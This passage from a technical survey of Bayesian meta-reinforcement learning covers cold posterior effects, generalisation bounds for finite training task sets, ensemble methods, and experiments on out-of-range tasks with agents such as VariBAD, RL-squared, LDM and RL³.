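van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found the effect in deep Q-learning, where a network learns the expected return of each action. (This is a different van der Vaart.) Their agent had a posterior over the weights of that network for a single game, so the uncertainty was not about which of several tasks it faced. It sampled one network, followed that network's preferred actions for a while, and sampled again. They tuned the settings for $\mathcal{T} = 1$ on one of the MinAtar games, which are simplified versions of Atari games, and then tried temperatures of 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0. Lower temperatures went with higher returns, even on the game used for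 tuning.

Since this agent acts by posterior sampling, part of the gain could come from less wasteful exploration, as with the beacon agent on its last attempt. But cooling also helped in Deep Sea, a problem designed to require exploration, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Even at a temperature of zero, the agent kept some variety, because it ran ten networks in parallel and still had ten separate point estimates to choose from.

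Van der Vaart and colleagues attribute the effect to the model's assumptions. The usual prior for the weights is Gaussian, but the weights of trained networks had more extreme values than a Gaussian would predict. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted them better, and using it as the prior raised returns at $\mathcal{T} = 1$. A prior fitted to networks trained on other environments raised them further and almost closed the gap to $\mathcal{T} = 0$ in three games. The better priors made little difference at $\mathcal{T} = 0$. This is fairly good evidence that wrong priors contributed to the effect. It also shows that a prior learned on some environments can help on others.

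The evidence on the likelihood is weaker. The standard likelihood assumes that the network's temporal-difference errors, the mismatches between its successive value estimates, follow a Gaussian distribution. Statistical tests rejected this assumption in all 19 environments. When van der Vaart and colleagues substituted the distribution of errors from an already trained agent, $\mathcal{T} = 1$ beat $\mathcal{T} = 0$ in every game except Asterix, where the agent learned nothing. This removed the cold posterior effect, but both temperatures did much worse than they had with the standard likelihood and the learned prior, probably because the new likelihood was hard to optimise.

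### Sharpening as a repair for approximate inference

A belief can also be too wide even when the prior and the likelihood are both correct. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear regression with the kind of Gaussian that VariBAD uses, in which all components are independent. Such approximations are too wide, on average, for inputs like those in the training data, although they are too narrow in most directions, as their reputation suggests.

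The two weights from the earlier GLiBRL example show how this happens. After one measurement of their sum, the exact posterior has a variance of 0.67 for the sum and 2 for the difference. The best independent Gaussian under the variational objective gives each weight a variance of 0.5, so the sum and the difference each have a variance of 1. This belief is too wide for further data of the same kind, which depend only on the sum, and a temperature of 0.67 corrects the width. For an input that depends on the difference, the belief is too narrow, and the right temperature is 2.

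The error can grow with the number of weights. In one example, where all the data lie along a single direction, the approximation was close to the exact posterior with 2 weights, but with 1,024 weights its predictions were almost as uncertain as they would be with no data. On real regression datasets, temperatures below 1 brought the predictions closest to the exact ones for familiar inputs, while unfamiliar inputs always needed higher temperatures, often above 1.

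Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared this explanation with the one based on priors. They trained image classifiers with seven approximate inference methods and up to four simple priors, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. The cold posterior effect depended on the inference method and hardly at all on the prior. It was strong with independent Gaussians, and weak or almost absent with methods that represent the posterior by several complete networks.

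This need not contradict the Q-learning results. Van der Vaart and colleagues sampled from the posterior without approximating it as a Gaussian, and Cheng and colleagues note that heavier-tailed priors also helped in earlier work with a similar sampler. An error in the prior may be visible only when the inference is good enough. Cheng and colleagues didn't test different likelihoods, and they used only three random seeds per setting.

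None of these experiments sharpened a belief about tasks. VariBAD and PEARL use independent Gaussians, so the mechanism that Odgers and colleagues describe could affect them, although the encoder can learn latent directions in which the components are almost independent. If the mechanism does affect them, tuning the temperature on validation data, as Cheng and colleagues recommend, is risky because a temperature that suits familiar tasks would probably be too low for out-of-range tasks, where the belief may already be too narrow.

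## How the training tasks limit the belief

An agent can learn a prior that gives zero probability to a held-out task, even one from the same family as its training tasks. Some researchers draw fresh tasks throughout meta-training, as Zintgraf and colleagues did with VariBAD, but often only a fixed set of $N$ tasks is available. The agent then learns its posterior from how often each history occurs in each of those tasks. In effect, its prior gives each training task a probability of $1/N$ and every other task a probability of zero.

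Suppose the goal can be anywhere on a line from 0 to 10, and the four training tasks have goals at 2, 4, 6 and 8. A sensor reports the goal's position with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. After 25 readings, the agent picks a spot and earns a reward of 1 if it is within 0.5 of the goal. This is easy in the training tasks. When the goal is at 4, for example, the log-likelihood of the readings is about 50 nats higher for a goal at 4 than for one at 6.

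If the goal is at 5, each reading $x$ adds $10 - 2x$ to the log odds of 4 over 6. This term averages zero but has a standard deviation of 2, so after 25 readings the log odds are typically about 10 nats from zero in either direction. The agent's belief then favours 4 or 6 by about 22,000 to 1, and the agent goes there and earns nothing. If its prior had covered the whole line evenly, its belief would have been centred near 5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and it would have succeeded about 99 per cent of the time. This is the concentration on a wrong task described earlier, except that the missing task is an ordinary member of the family.

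More training tasks narrow the gaps between training goals. If the training goals are random, the chance that a new goal lies within 0.5 of at least one of them is roughly $1 - 0.9^N$, which is 65 per cent for 10 goals and 96 per cent for 30. On a ten-by-ten square, reaching 96 per cent takes about 400 goals.

A trained network may not behave like this exact posterior. Training determines its output only for histories that occur in training, which almost never include 25 readings that average 5. The network may interpolate and go to 5, or it may go to 4 or 6, and all three are equally good by the training objective.

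### Memorised tasks

*Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) gives an extreme example. A bandit has two arms, each paying a fixed amount drawn at random between 0 and 1. With enough pulls, the sensible plan is to try both arms and keep the better one. But in a training set of 1,000 such bandits, no two share a payoff, so a single pull identifies the bandit. An agent that has memorised the set can pull the first arm, get 0.3172, and know whether the second pays more. The entropy of its belief falls from about 10 bits to zero after that pull, and the belief is always correct in training.

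On a new bandit, the first payoff has zero probability under every training task. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, and the training objective doesn't determine what the agent does next. Tamar and colleagues point out that a policy can be optimal on every training bandit and still settle on the worse arm of every other bandit.

Something similar seems to happen in practice. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) used Maze, a game from the Procgen benchmark with procedurally generated levels. They removed the walls and the goal from the image and trained a recurrent agent on 128 mazes. It solved 85 per cent of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones. Their explanation is that the agent finds walls by trying to move, works out from its movements which training maze it is in, and then follows the route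 it has learned. This fits the results well, though they didn't decode the agent's memory to check it.

### A bound from stability

Tamar and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, the number of training tasks needed to guarantee a nearly Bayes-optimal policy for the whole family can grow exponentially with the number of steps $T$. In their example, each task has a binary code of $T$ digits, and each step reveals one digit, with a small chance of error. At the end the agent chooses between two actions, and the right one depends on the whole code in an arbitrary way.

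Codes of 20 digits give about a million tasks. A random sample of a million still misses about 37 per cent of them, because some codes are drawn more than once. When the agent meets a missing code, it assigns its posterior probability to training codes that differ by one digit, as if it had misread that digit. Because the right action for each code is arbitrary, those training codes give no clue to the right action for the missing one, and the agent is wrong about half the time.

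Tamar and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training objective. For every history $h$, the penalty is $\lambda$ times the $L_2$ norm of the agent's action probabilities. With two actions, that norm is 1 if the agent always picks the same one and about 0.71 if it picks each with equal probability, so the penalty favours less deterministic policies without changing the belief.

The penalty makes training stable, in the sense that removing one of the $N$ tasks and retraining changes the expected cost on any task only slightly. A policy that depends little on any single training task should do about as well on new tasks as on the old ones. Their bound makes this precise. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training tasks,

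$$\text{regret} \le 2\lambda T + \frac{2\kappa}{\lambda N} + \left(\frac{4\kappa}{\lambda} + 3CT\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}, \qquad \kappa = 2D^2C^2T^2|\mathcal{A}|.$$

Regret here is the extra expected cost compared with the Bayes-optimal policy for the true task distribution, $C$ is the largest cost of a single step, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The first term comes from the penalty itself. The other terms shrink as $N$ or $\lambda$ grows, except that the part with $3CT$ does not depend on $\lambda$. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the bound falls roughly as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many tasks.

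The difficulty is that $D$ can be very large. Tamar and colleagues assume that, under the same policy, no history is more than $D$ times as probable in one task as in another. If one step's outcome can be $q$ times as probable in one task as in another, $D$ can be as large as $q^T$. For the beacon, $q$ is 7, and 20 readings give a $D$ of about $8 \times 10^{16}$. In the grid with a hidden goal, $D$ is infinite, because a reward in a given cell is possible in only one task. Adding a little noise to every transition makes $D$ finite but still enormous.

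A belief is meant to identify the current task, but this assumption limits how well it can. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two tasks by the ratio that $D$ limits, so no history can change those odds by more than a factor of $D$. Moving from even odds to 1,000 to 1 therefore requires a $D$ of at least 1,000. With that value, two actions, ten steps and costs of at most 1, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is uninformative until $N$ exceeds $10^{18}$. The bound is most informative for families whose tasks are hard to tell apart, where a belief cannot concentrate much anyway.

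The result is much better when the family contains finitely many tasks. $D$ disappears, and with high probability the regret is at most

$$2\lambda T + \sqrt{\frac{C^2T^2}{2N\delta} + \frac{48\,C^3T^3|\mathcal{A}|}{2\delta\lambda N P_{\min}}},$$

ignoring terms that shrink exponentially, where $P_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest task. With $\lambda = N^{-1/3}$, this falls as $N^{-1/3}$ and grows only polynomially with $T$. But the improvement comes from repetition. If there are 100 equally likely tasks and 1,000 training draws, each task is almost certain to have appeared in training, so the test contains hardly anything new.

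Tamar and colleagues call their results somewhat pessimistic, particularly for agents that get several attempts. In the example with binary codes, an agent with $k$ attempts could try one action and switch if it was wrong, losing at most the first attempt whatever its training tasks were.

### Estimating the task distribution first

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, change the prior instead of the policy. They first estimate the density of tasks from the training sample, then train a policy on tasks drawn from that estimate. Their estimator, kernel density estimation, places a bump of width $h$ on every training task $w_i$. In one dimension, with Gaussian bumps, it is

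$$\hat f(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(w;\, w_i, h^2).$$

For the four goals on the line, a width of 1 makes position 5 almost as probable as position 4. After 25 readings that average 5, the belief is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, much as if the prior had covered the whole line. With a width of 0.1, the same readings leave the belief split between peaks at about 4.2 and 5.8, and the agent misses the goal.

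Let $f$ be the true density. The regret of the Bayes-optimal policy for the estimate is at most

$$2CT \int \big|f(w) - \hat f(w)\big|\, dw.$$

The proof replaces one prior with the other for two policies, which changes each policy's expected cost by at most $CT$ times the integral. The resulting bound is linear in the horizon, whereas the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues for Thompson sampling with a wrong prior is quadratic. With a total-variation distance of 0.01, 50 steps and costs of at most 1, it limits the regret to 2, while theirs gave 50. However, the two bounds apply to different kinds of agent, and the lower limit requires a policy that is exactly Bayes-optimal for the estimated prior.

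The number of tasks needed depends on the dimension $d$ of the task description. For a sufficiently smooth density and the best width, the estimation error falls as $(\log N / N)^{1/(2+d)}$. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 8 times as many tasks in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten. An unstructured family of MDPs with ten states, five actions and two possible costs has 600 dimensions, too many for this rate to be practical. Many families vary in only a few ways, however. Rimon and colleagues extend the bound to tasks that lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. The rate then depends on the smaller dimension, but the bound includes an extra error that grows with $T^2$.

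| | Penalised policy (Tamar and colleagues) | Estimated density (Rimon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of more training tasks | Falls as about $N^{-1/4}$ | Falls as about $N^{-1/(2+d)}$ |
| Effect of a longer horizon | Can be exponential, through $D$ | Linear |
| Main requirement | Every history possible in every task | A smooth density in few dimensions |
| Finite set of tasks | About $N^{-1/3}$ | About $N^{-1/2}$ |

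For a finite set of tasks, Rimon and colleagues estimate the prior by counting how often each task occurs, without smoothing. The estimated prior is then the training sample itself, so the policy they analyse is the one that ordinary training aims for, with no penalty. Their bound for this policy is still better than the one for the penalised policy. Regularisation therefore seems to matter mainly when new tasks differ from all the training tasks.

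Rimon and colleagues also tried the idea with VariBAD, on the task of finding a goal on a semicircle. They estimated a density over the encoder's output at the end of each episode, when the agent has the most information about the task. They then sampled imagined tasks from this density and used the decoder to generate their rewards. They tested each agent on 50 new goals, with 15 random seeds. With 20 or 30 training goals, the imagined tasks raised the average return modestly. With 40, plain VariBAD was already close to optimal, and with 10 both versions failed. On this easy one-dimensional family, a few dozen training tasks were enough for the network to generalise to new goals without imagined tasks, which is far fewer than either theory would require.

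### The epistemic POMDP

A finite training set leaves an agent uncertain even when it can see everything that defines the task. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance that shows where they are, or peek through the windows of the enclosures. Peeking works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. Reading the map works every time in the training zoos, because the robot can memorise those maps, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5 per cent of the time, peeking would work better.

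Ghosh and colleagues formalise this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the agent could learn from its training tasks, and let $M$ be one complete hypothesis about how the environment works, including the parts it has never seen. Each episode draws an $M$ from the posterior $p(M \mid \mathcal{D})$ and hides it from the agent. They call the result the epistemic POMDP, and if the prior is right, a policy's value in it equals its expected return at test time:

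$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

This is the same construction as the Bayes-adaptive MDP, but the initial belief includes all the uncertainty that remains after seeing the training data. An agent that has learned the empirical prior over $N$ tasks ignores that uncertainty.

Their illustrative experiment lets an agent guess repeatedly at which of ten categories a pictured piece of clothing belongs to. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends after a correct guess or 20 guesses. They trained a standard agent, a deep Q-network, on 10,000 images. On a new image, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until the episode ended. An agent that guessed at random after a first mistake did better, and one that worked through the categories from most to least likely did better still. All three did equally well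 on the training images, where their first guesses were right.

A small calculation shows how much the strategies differ. Suppose only two categories are plausible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likelier category, up to 20 times | 2.0 |
| Draw each guess from the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Draw each guess from 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.6 |
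| Guess the likelier category, then the other | 0.1 |

The last strategy is Bayes-optimal, but it requires the agent to remember its past guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best strategy without memory draws each category with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability, which is equivalent to a temperature of 2. Here, the resulting probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. An agent that can't update its belief during the episode does best by acting as if the belief were more spread out than it is.

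They also prove that acting as if certain can be arbitrarily bad, even when the agent is very probably right. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 99 per cent of the possible environments and loses 199 per step in the rest. Always taking it is optimal in those 99 per cent, but loses 1 per step on average across all of them, twice as much as choosing at random between it and an action that earns nothing. This is consistent with the earlier loss bound $\varepsilon V$ because $V$ is very large here.

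Adding randomness everywhere doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent should be random only where it is uncertain. In one of their constructions, the goal is at the far left or the far right of a branching tree, with equal probability. The best memoryless policy chooses a side at random at the top and then keeps to it. With 20 levels, it reaches the goal on half of its attempts. If it also took a wrong turn 10 per cent of the time at each lower level, it would succeed on only about 7 per cent.

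### Ensembles as a stand-in for uncertainty

To approximate this, Ghosh and colleagues trained an ensemble of four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels. Their method, LEEP, penalises each policy for differing from a combined policy, which takes the highest probability any member gives each action and rescales these to sum to one. If two members always choose "left" and two always choose "right", the combined policy picks each half the time, and if all four agree, it follows them. It has no memory, so it cannot use earlier steps in the episode to identify which member was right.

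LEEP was tested in 2021 on four Procgen games, with 200 training levels and five random seeds. Its test returns were clearly higher than those of PPO, the standard method, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and similar in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO ended up worse than its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty also beat PPO, though by less, so part of the gain came from using several networks.

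Zisselman and colleagues improved on LEEP by replacing its random actions with deliberate exploration. When the policies in their ensemble disagree on an action, the agent follows a separate policy trained to visit as many different states as possible. The agent solved 83 per cent of new Maze levels, compared with a previous best of 66 per cent. After training on 200 levels, the exploration policy scored only 1.7 per cent lower on new mazes than on the training mazes, whereas a policy trained to earn rewards scored 38.8 per cent lower. Giving the reward-seeking policy a memory made it generalise worse, as would be expected if it used the memory to recognise training levels.

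Ensembles may work for reasons other than uncertainty about the task. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) copy a finished policy into several new networks and average their outputs. They prove, under strict assumptions, that a larger ensemble and more varied training states improve a bound on test performance. In experiments, such ensembles generalised significantly better than the original agent. They explain this through symmetry. For example, if a robot arm trains in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, an average of many networks responds more consistently to the orientations in between. This explanation doesn't involve a belief, and it could also account for some of LEEP's gain.

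A more direct test comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from stored data and can't try anything out until it is deployed. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) fits an ensemble of models to the data, treats it as the posterior, and trains a recurrent agent to maximise its average return over the ensemble. Unlike LEEP's agent, this one can use its memory to learn which model fits. Most offline methods are conservative, meaning they penalise actions the data don't cover.

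A two-armed bandit shows how a Bayesian agent differs from a conservative one. Suppose the data contain pulls of only one arm, which gives a reward half the time. A sufficiently conservative agent always pulls that arm. The Bayesian agent briefly tries the other arm and keeps pulling it if it is better. This loses a little reward when the other arm is worse and gains a lot when it is much better. Across 33 datasets, mostly from simulated control problems, the Bayesian method did about as well overall as the leading conservative methods and had the best results to date on seven. On realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. This roughly matches the theory, which predicts less advantage with good data because the agent has little left to learn.

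### When a fixed response is better

An agent may also finish meta-training with no useful belief because it never needed one. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, study a bandit in which one arm always pays 0. The other pays $\mu$ on average, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The value of $\mu$ varies between tasks, with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. If the agent tries the uncertain arm $n$ times and then commits to whichever arm looks better, its expected total reward over $T$ pulls is

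$$-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu \cdot \mathbf{1}(\hat\mu_n > 0)\big],$$

where $\hat\mu_n$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after $n$ pulls and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

When $\sigma_p = \sigma_l = 1$, the uncertain arm is better in 16 per cent of tasks. With 100 pulls, the best plan is to try it twice, which earns about 2.3 on average. With 20 pulls, trying it even once loses about 0.5 on average, so the agent should always choose the safe arm. If the noise doubles to $\sigma_l = 2$, exploring isn't worthwhile even with 100 pulls. The agent should also ignore the uncertain arm when $\sigma_p$ is so small that this arm is hardly ever better. A fixed response can therefore be Bayes-optimal even when tasks differ in ways that matter, if learning how the current task differs takes too long.

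RL-squared agents trained on these bandits behaved much as the theory predicts, with a sharp boundary between exploring and never exploring. When learning was worthwhile, the agent's hidden state, which serves as its memory, moved towards one of two regions depending on which arm was better, but when it wasn't, the hidden state moved to the same region in both cases. Lange and Sprekeler also trained 1,000 networks, each with different random starting weights, on a task near the boundary where learning is slightly better. Some learned to explore and others never tried the uncertain arm, so whether an agent acquires a belief can depend on chance.

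The length of training trials has similar effects in a six-by-six grid with three rewarded objects. The smallest reward is always in the same place, the medium one is in one of five places, and the largest is in one of eleven. Agents trained with short trials walked straight to the small reward every time. With longer trials, they learned to search for the medium reward and then for the largest. When Lange and Sprekeler gave agents more or less time than in training, the reward per step fell as the mismatch grew, and extra time didn't help agents that had never learned to search.

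A small training set can have the same effect as a narrow family. In the bandit with $\sigma_p = 1$, if ten training tasks are drawn at random, there is an 18 per cent chance that the uncertain arm is worse in all of them. An agent trained on such a set gains nothing by exploring, however long its trials are, so it will ignore the uncertain arm on new tasks where that arm is better.

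## Experiments on unseen tasks

Most experiments on unseen tasks compare whole agents, which differ in much more than how concentrated their beliefs are. One agent may do better on a new task because its belief is narrower, because its belief is more accurate, or because its policy uses the belief better. Isolating the effect of concentration would require measuring how narrow the beliefs are and, ideally, varying only that. It also matters whether the new tasks were held-out or out-of-range, because a good prior covers only the held-out ones.

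Zintgraf and colleagues predicted that VariBAD would fail in two ways on out-of-range tasks. Its inference would be wrong, because the prior or the updates would no longer fit, and its policy would be unable to interpret the changed belief. They thought the fix might involve training the encoder and decoder further, and either changing the policy or planning explicitly. Narrowing the belief fixes neither problem, because if the inference is wrong, narrowing only concentrates the belief on the wrong task, and a policy that can't interpret a belief may do no better with a narrower one.

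### Goals that were never in training

In *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, Lee and Chung (2021) tested several agents on a larger version of VariBAD's grid with 45 possible goal cells. The agents trained on goals in 18 cells and then had to find goals in the other 27, so every test task was out of range. An agent had four episodes of 30 steps for each task, and two episodes are enough to visit every cell and so find any goal.

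An exact Bayesian agent whose prior covers only the 18 training goals has no reason to search the whole grid. Once it has found 17 of the training cells empty, the entropy of its posterior has dropped from 4.2 bits to zero, and it is certain that the goal is in the remaining cell. If that cell is empty too, the agent has ruled out every task in its prior, and applying Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

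If the prior instead assigns 10 per cent to the other 27 cells, then after the same 17 failures the last training cell has a probability of only 1/3, and the other cells share 2/3. The entropy is 4.1 bits. This belief is far less concentrated than the first, but only this one can lead the agent to the goal. Changing the temperature could not turn the first belief into the second, because the first gives the other cells zero probability, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

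Lee and Chung's method, Latent Dynamics Mixture (LDM), widens the range of tasks by training the agent on imaginary ones. Fourteen copies of the agent train on real tasks in parallel, while a separate network like VariBAD's encoder infers a latent vector $m^{(i)}$ for each task. LDM then mixes these vectors:

$$\hat m = \sum_{i=1}^{14} \alpha^{(i)} m^{(i)}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{14} \alpha^{(i)} = 1.$$

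A decoder turns the mixture into rewards. For example, if one task rewards running east and another rewards running north, an equal mixture may reward running north-east. Two more copies of the agent act in the ordinary environment but receive these imaginary rewards instead of the real ones. All the copies share one policy network with a recurrent memory, as in RL-squared. The agent therefore practises both encoding unfamiliar rewards and acting on that encoding, which addresses both failures that Zintgraf and colleagues predicted. The results do not show which kind of practice mattered more.

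The method works only if the decoder can predict a reward in a cell that never contained a goal. An ordinary decoder learns from the cell's position alone that there is never a reward there, and ignores the latent vector. Lee and Chung therefore randomly dropped 70 per cent of the decoder's position input during training, which forced it to rely on the latent vector. As a side effect, the decoder gave the test goals some probability before the agent had moved, so the starting belief was broader, as in the calculation with the reserved 10 per cent.

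By the fourth episode, LDM, VariBAD and RL-squared all performed optimally on the training goals. LDM's agent reached an average of 19 of the 27 test goals over eight random seeds, while VariBAD failed on most of them. In a trial that Lee and Chung illustrate, LDM's agent searched the training cells first, then the others, and went straight to the goal from the second episode on.

RL-squared's test return was high early in training but fell as training went on. Lee and Chung attribute this to overfitting. The decline could have occurred because the belief held in the agent's memory became increasingly concentrated on the 18 training goals, or because the agent learned a more efficient route. The best route through the training cells misses most of the test cells, so a half-trained agent that wanders may reach more test goals by accident. Lee and Chung report returns and goals reached, not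 the width of the agents' beliefs, so their results don't favour either explanation.

Experiments with simulated robots gave similar results. The four-legged ant trained on running in four directions at right angles to one another and then had to run along the diagonals. In another problem, its training goals were less than 1 unit or at least 2.5 units from the start, and its test goals were 1.75 units away. The half-cheetah trained on target speeds below 0.5 and above 3 and was tested on speeds in between. LDM did better than every other agent trained on the same tasks, but a version of VariBAD that had also trained on the test tasks did best. The ordinary VariBAD agent had the same design and struggled on the test tasks, so the gap between the two versions comes from their training tasks and not from the form of the belief.

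All these test tasks lie between training tasks, which suits a method based on mixing. To test goals outside the training range, Lee and Chung moved the outermost training goals inwards and varied $\beta$, which controls the mixing weights. The weights lie between 0 and 1 when $\beta = 1$, but with $\beta = 2$ and 14 tasks they can range from −0.07 to 1.93, so a mixture can go beyond the tasks it combines. Raising $\beta$ improved returns on the outer goals but lowered them on the inner ones. The ant's goal problem also needed $\beta = 2$, because its training goals surround the start and ordinary averages mostly fall near the centre. Choosing $\beta$ would be hard for a designer who doesn't know how future tasks will differ.

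Another way to prepare for new tasks is to train the encoder so that tasks with similar rewards and dynamics get similar beliefs. A new task should then produce a belief close to one the policy was trained on. This has raised returns on locomotion and robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, but it rearranges the whole latent space, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of width. Similar beliefs can also mislead the policy, because two goals on either side of a wall may be centimetres apart and still require completely different routes.

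### Continuing to train on the new task

RL-squared and VariBAD normally keep their weights fixed on a new task. Xiong and colleagues tested how well they cope with out-of-range tasks in this way, and how much they gain if training continues. In the simplest problem, an agent starts at the centre of a circle and must reach a goal on its edge. The training goals all lie in one quarter of the circle and the test goals in another. Xiong and colleagues scored each agent by

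$$\frac{R_{\text{adapted}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}} - R_{\text{untrained}}},$$

where $R$ is the return on the test task. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on that task alone from scratch, and 0 means it did no better than a network with random weights. The table gives averages over all pairs of different training and test regions, with three seeds for each. It includes MAML, which always adapts by changing its weights.

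| Agent | Navigation | Navigation with sparse rewards | Half-cheetah at a new speed | From half-cheetah to ant, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-squared, fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RL-squared, continued training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, continued training | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

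The negative scores in the navigation column are striking because the reward at each step was minus the distance to the goal, so a few steps in different directions would have revealed where the goal was. A rough calculation shows how badly RL-squared used this information. Suppose an untrained network stays near the centre, at distance 1 from every goal, and a network trained from scratch ends up at the goal. An agent that ignores the rewards and always goes to the middle of its training quarter would end up about 1.57 from the goal on average and score about −0.57. RL-squared's −0.49 is not much better. VariBAD scored somewhat higher, but still did worse than an untrained network.

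Continued training raised VariBAD's navigation score to 0.91, but this differs from adapting with fixed weights, which happens within a few episodes. Continued training took up to 2 million steps in navigation and up to 10 million between the half-cheetah and the ant. For most new regions in navigation, both VariBAD and RL-squared took longer to reach their best return than an agent trained from scratch. As a rule of thumb, however, earlier training sped up learning on the half-cheetah if the new speed was closer to the training speed than to standing still.

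In the version with sparse rewards, an agent gets no reward until it is close to the goal. MAML kept exploring in the direction of its training goals and never received a reward, so its gradients stayed at zero and it learned nothing. VariBAD with fixed weights, trained on goals to the left, likewise followed one path to the left even when the goal was on the right. Once its weights began to change, it moved more randomly and sometimes reached the goal. Xiong and colleagues suggest that updates to the encoder and the value estimate disturbed the policy enough to make it explore, which would mean that disrupting the agent's belief helped because the belief was wrong.

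In another experiment, meta-training continued on several tasks from the new region before testing on others from that region. VariBAD then scored 0.99 in navigation and 0.79 with sparse rewards. The extra training amounts to giving the agent a new prior, so the test tasks become held-out tasks rather than out-of-range ones.

In practice, someone has to notice that the task is out of range. Xiong and colleagues found that updating the weights on every task can temporarily reduce performance on familiar ones. Their updates also changed the encoder and the policy together, so we can't tell from the improvement whether inference or interpretation was the main problem.

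### Value estimates as a second source of information

RL³, by Bhatia and colleagues, adds an ordinary reinforcement-learning routine to RL-squared so that the policy has other information to use when its belief is unreliable. The routine starts afresh on every task. It builds a simple model from the transitions and rewards the agent has experienced, then calculates the value of each action by planning in that model. The policy receives these values as extra inputs, together with the number of times the agent has tried each action in the current state.

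The estimates use data from the current task only, so they don't depend on the training distribution. With enough varied experience, they approach the true action values. An agent that always picks the action with the highest value then acts optimally, whether or not the task resembles any in training. Early in a trial the estimates are poor, so the agent has to rely more on what it learned in meta-training. In Bhatia and colleagues' method, the network learns when to rely on each.

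Two of the three RL³ tests outside the training distribution changed how common each task was but did not clearly add tasks that training had ruled out. In a five-armed bandit, each arm's success probability was drawn uniformly in training and from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 in the test. RL³ earned 434.9 over 500 pulls and RL² earned 430.2, with standard errors of 2.8. On the original bandits, they earned 393.2 and 392.1. The test on random MDPs used more predictable transitions than training. RL³ was slightly ahead in short trials, and its lead grew in longer ones. The lead also grew with trial length on the training distribution, so this result is mainly evidence about long trials.

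The third test used 13-by-13 grids with obstacles, slippery tiles and dangerous tiles, which end the episode with a penalty of 100. On ordinary tiles, the agent slipped sideways with probability 0.2. When Bhatia and colleagues removed this randomness, both RL³ and RL-squared did better, and RL³ scored 80 per cent more than RL-squared. RL³ also scored clearly higher when they added obstacles, slippery tiles or dangerous tiles, and when they placed the goal only in corners.

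However, RL³ was already ahead on the grids it had trained for, so a lead on modified grids doesn't by itself show that it generalises better. On the grids with more slippery tiles, both agents lost about the same number of points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the large gain on grids without randomness to the value estimates, which converge faster when outcomes are predictable, an explanation that doesn't involve the agent's belief.

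Bhatia and colleagues also argue that value estimates help the agent identify its task, because two tasks rarely have the same values everywhere. If that is right, RL³ may both form a better belief and depend on it less, and we can't separate these two effects using returns alone. On the largest grids, RL³ needed about twice as much computation per trial, although merging neighbouring tiles for the value estimates cut the extra computation to 10 per cent with little loss in most cases. They tested the method only on problems with small sets of discrete states.

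### Acting on rewards never used in training

MetaBFM attacks the problem of the policy that can't interpret a new belief. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, combine meta-reinforcement learning with a behaviour foundation model, which learns to pursue many possible goals without receiving rewards from a designer. The model turns each state into a vector of features $\phi(s)$ and treats a task's reward as a weighted sum of them:

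$$r(s) \approx \phi(s)^{\top} z.$$

During training, the agent practises with many weight vectors $z$. On a new task, it uses least squares to find the $z$ that best fits the rewards it has seen so far, and follows the policy for that $z$.

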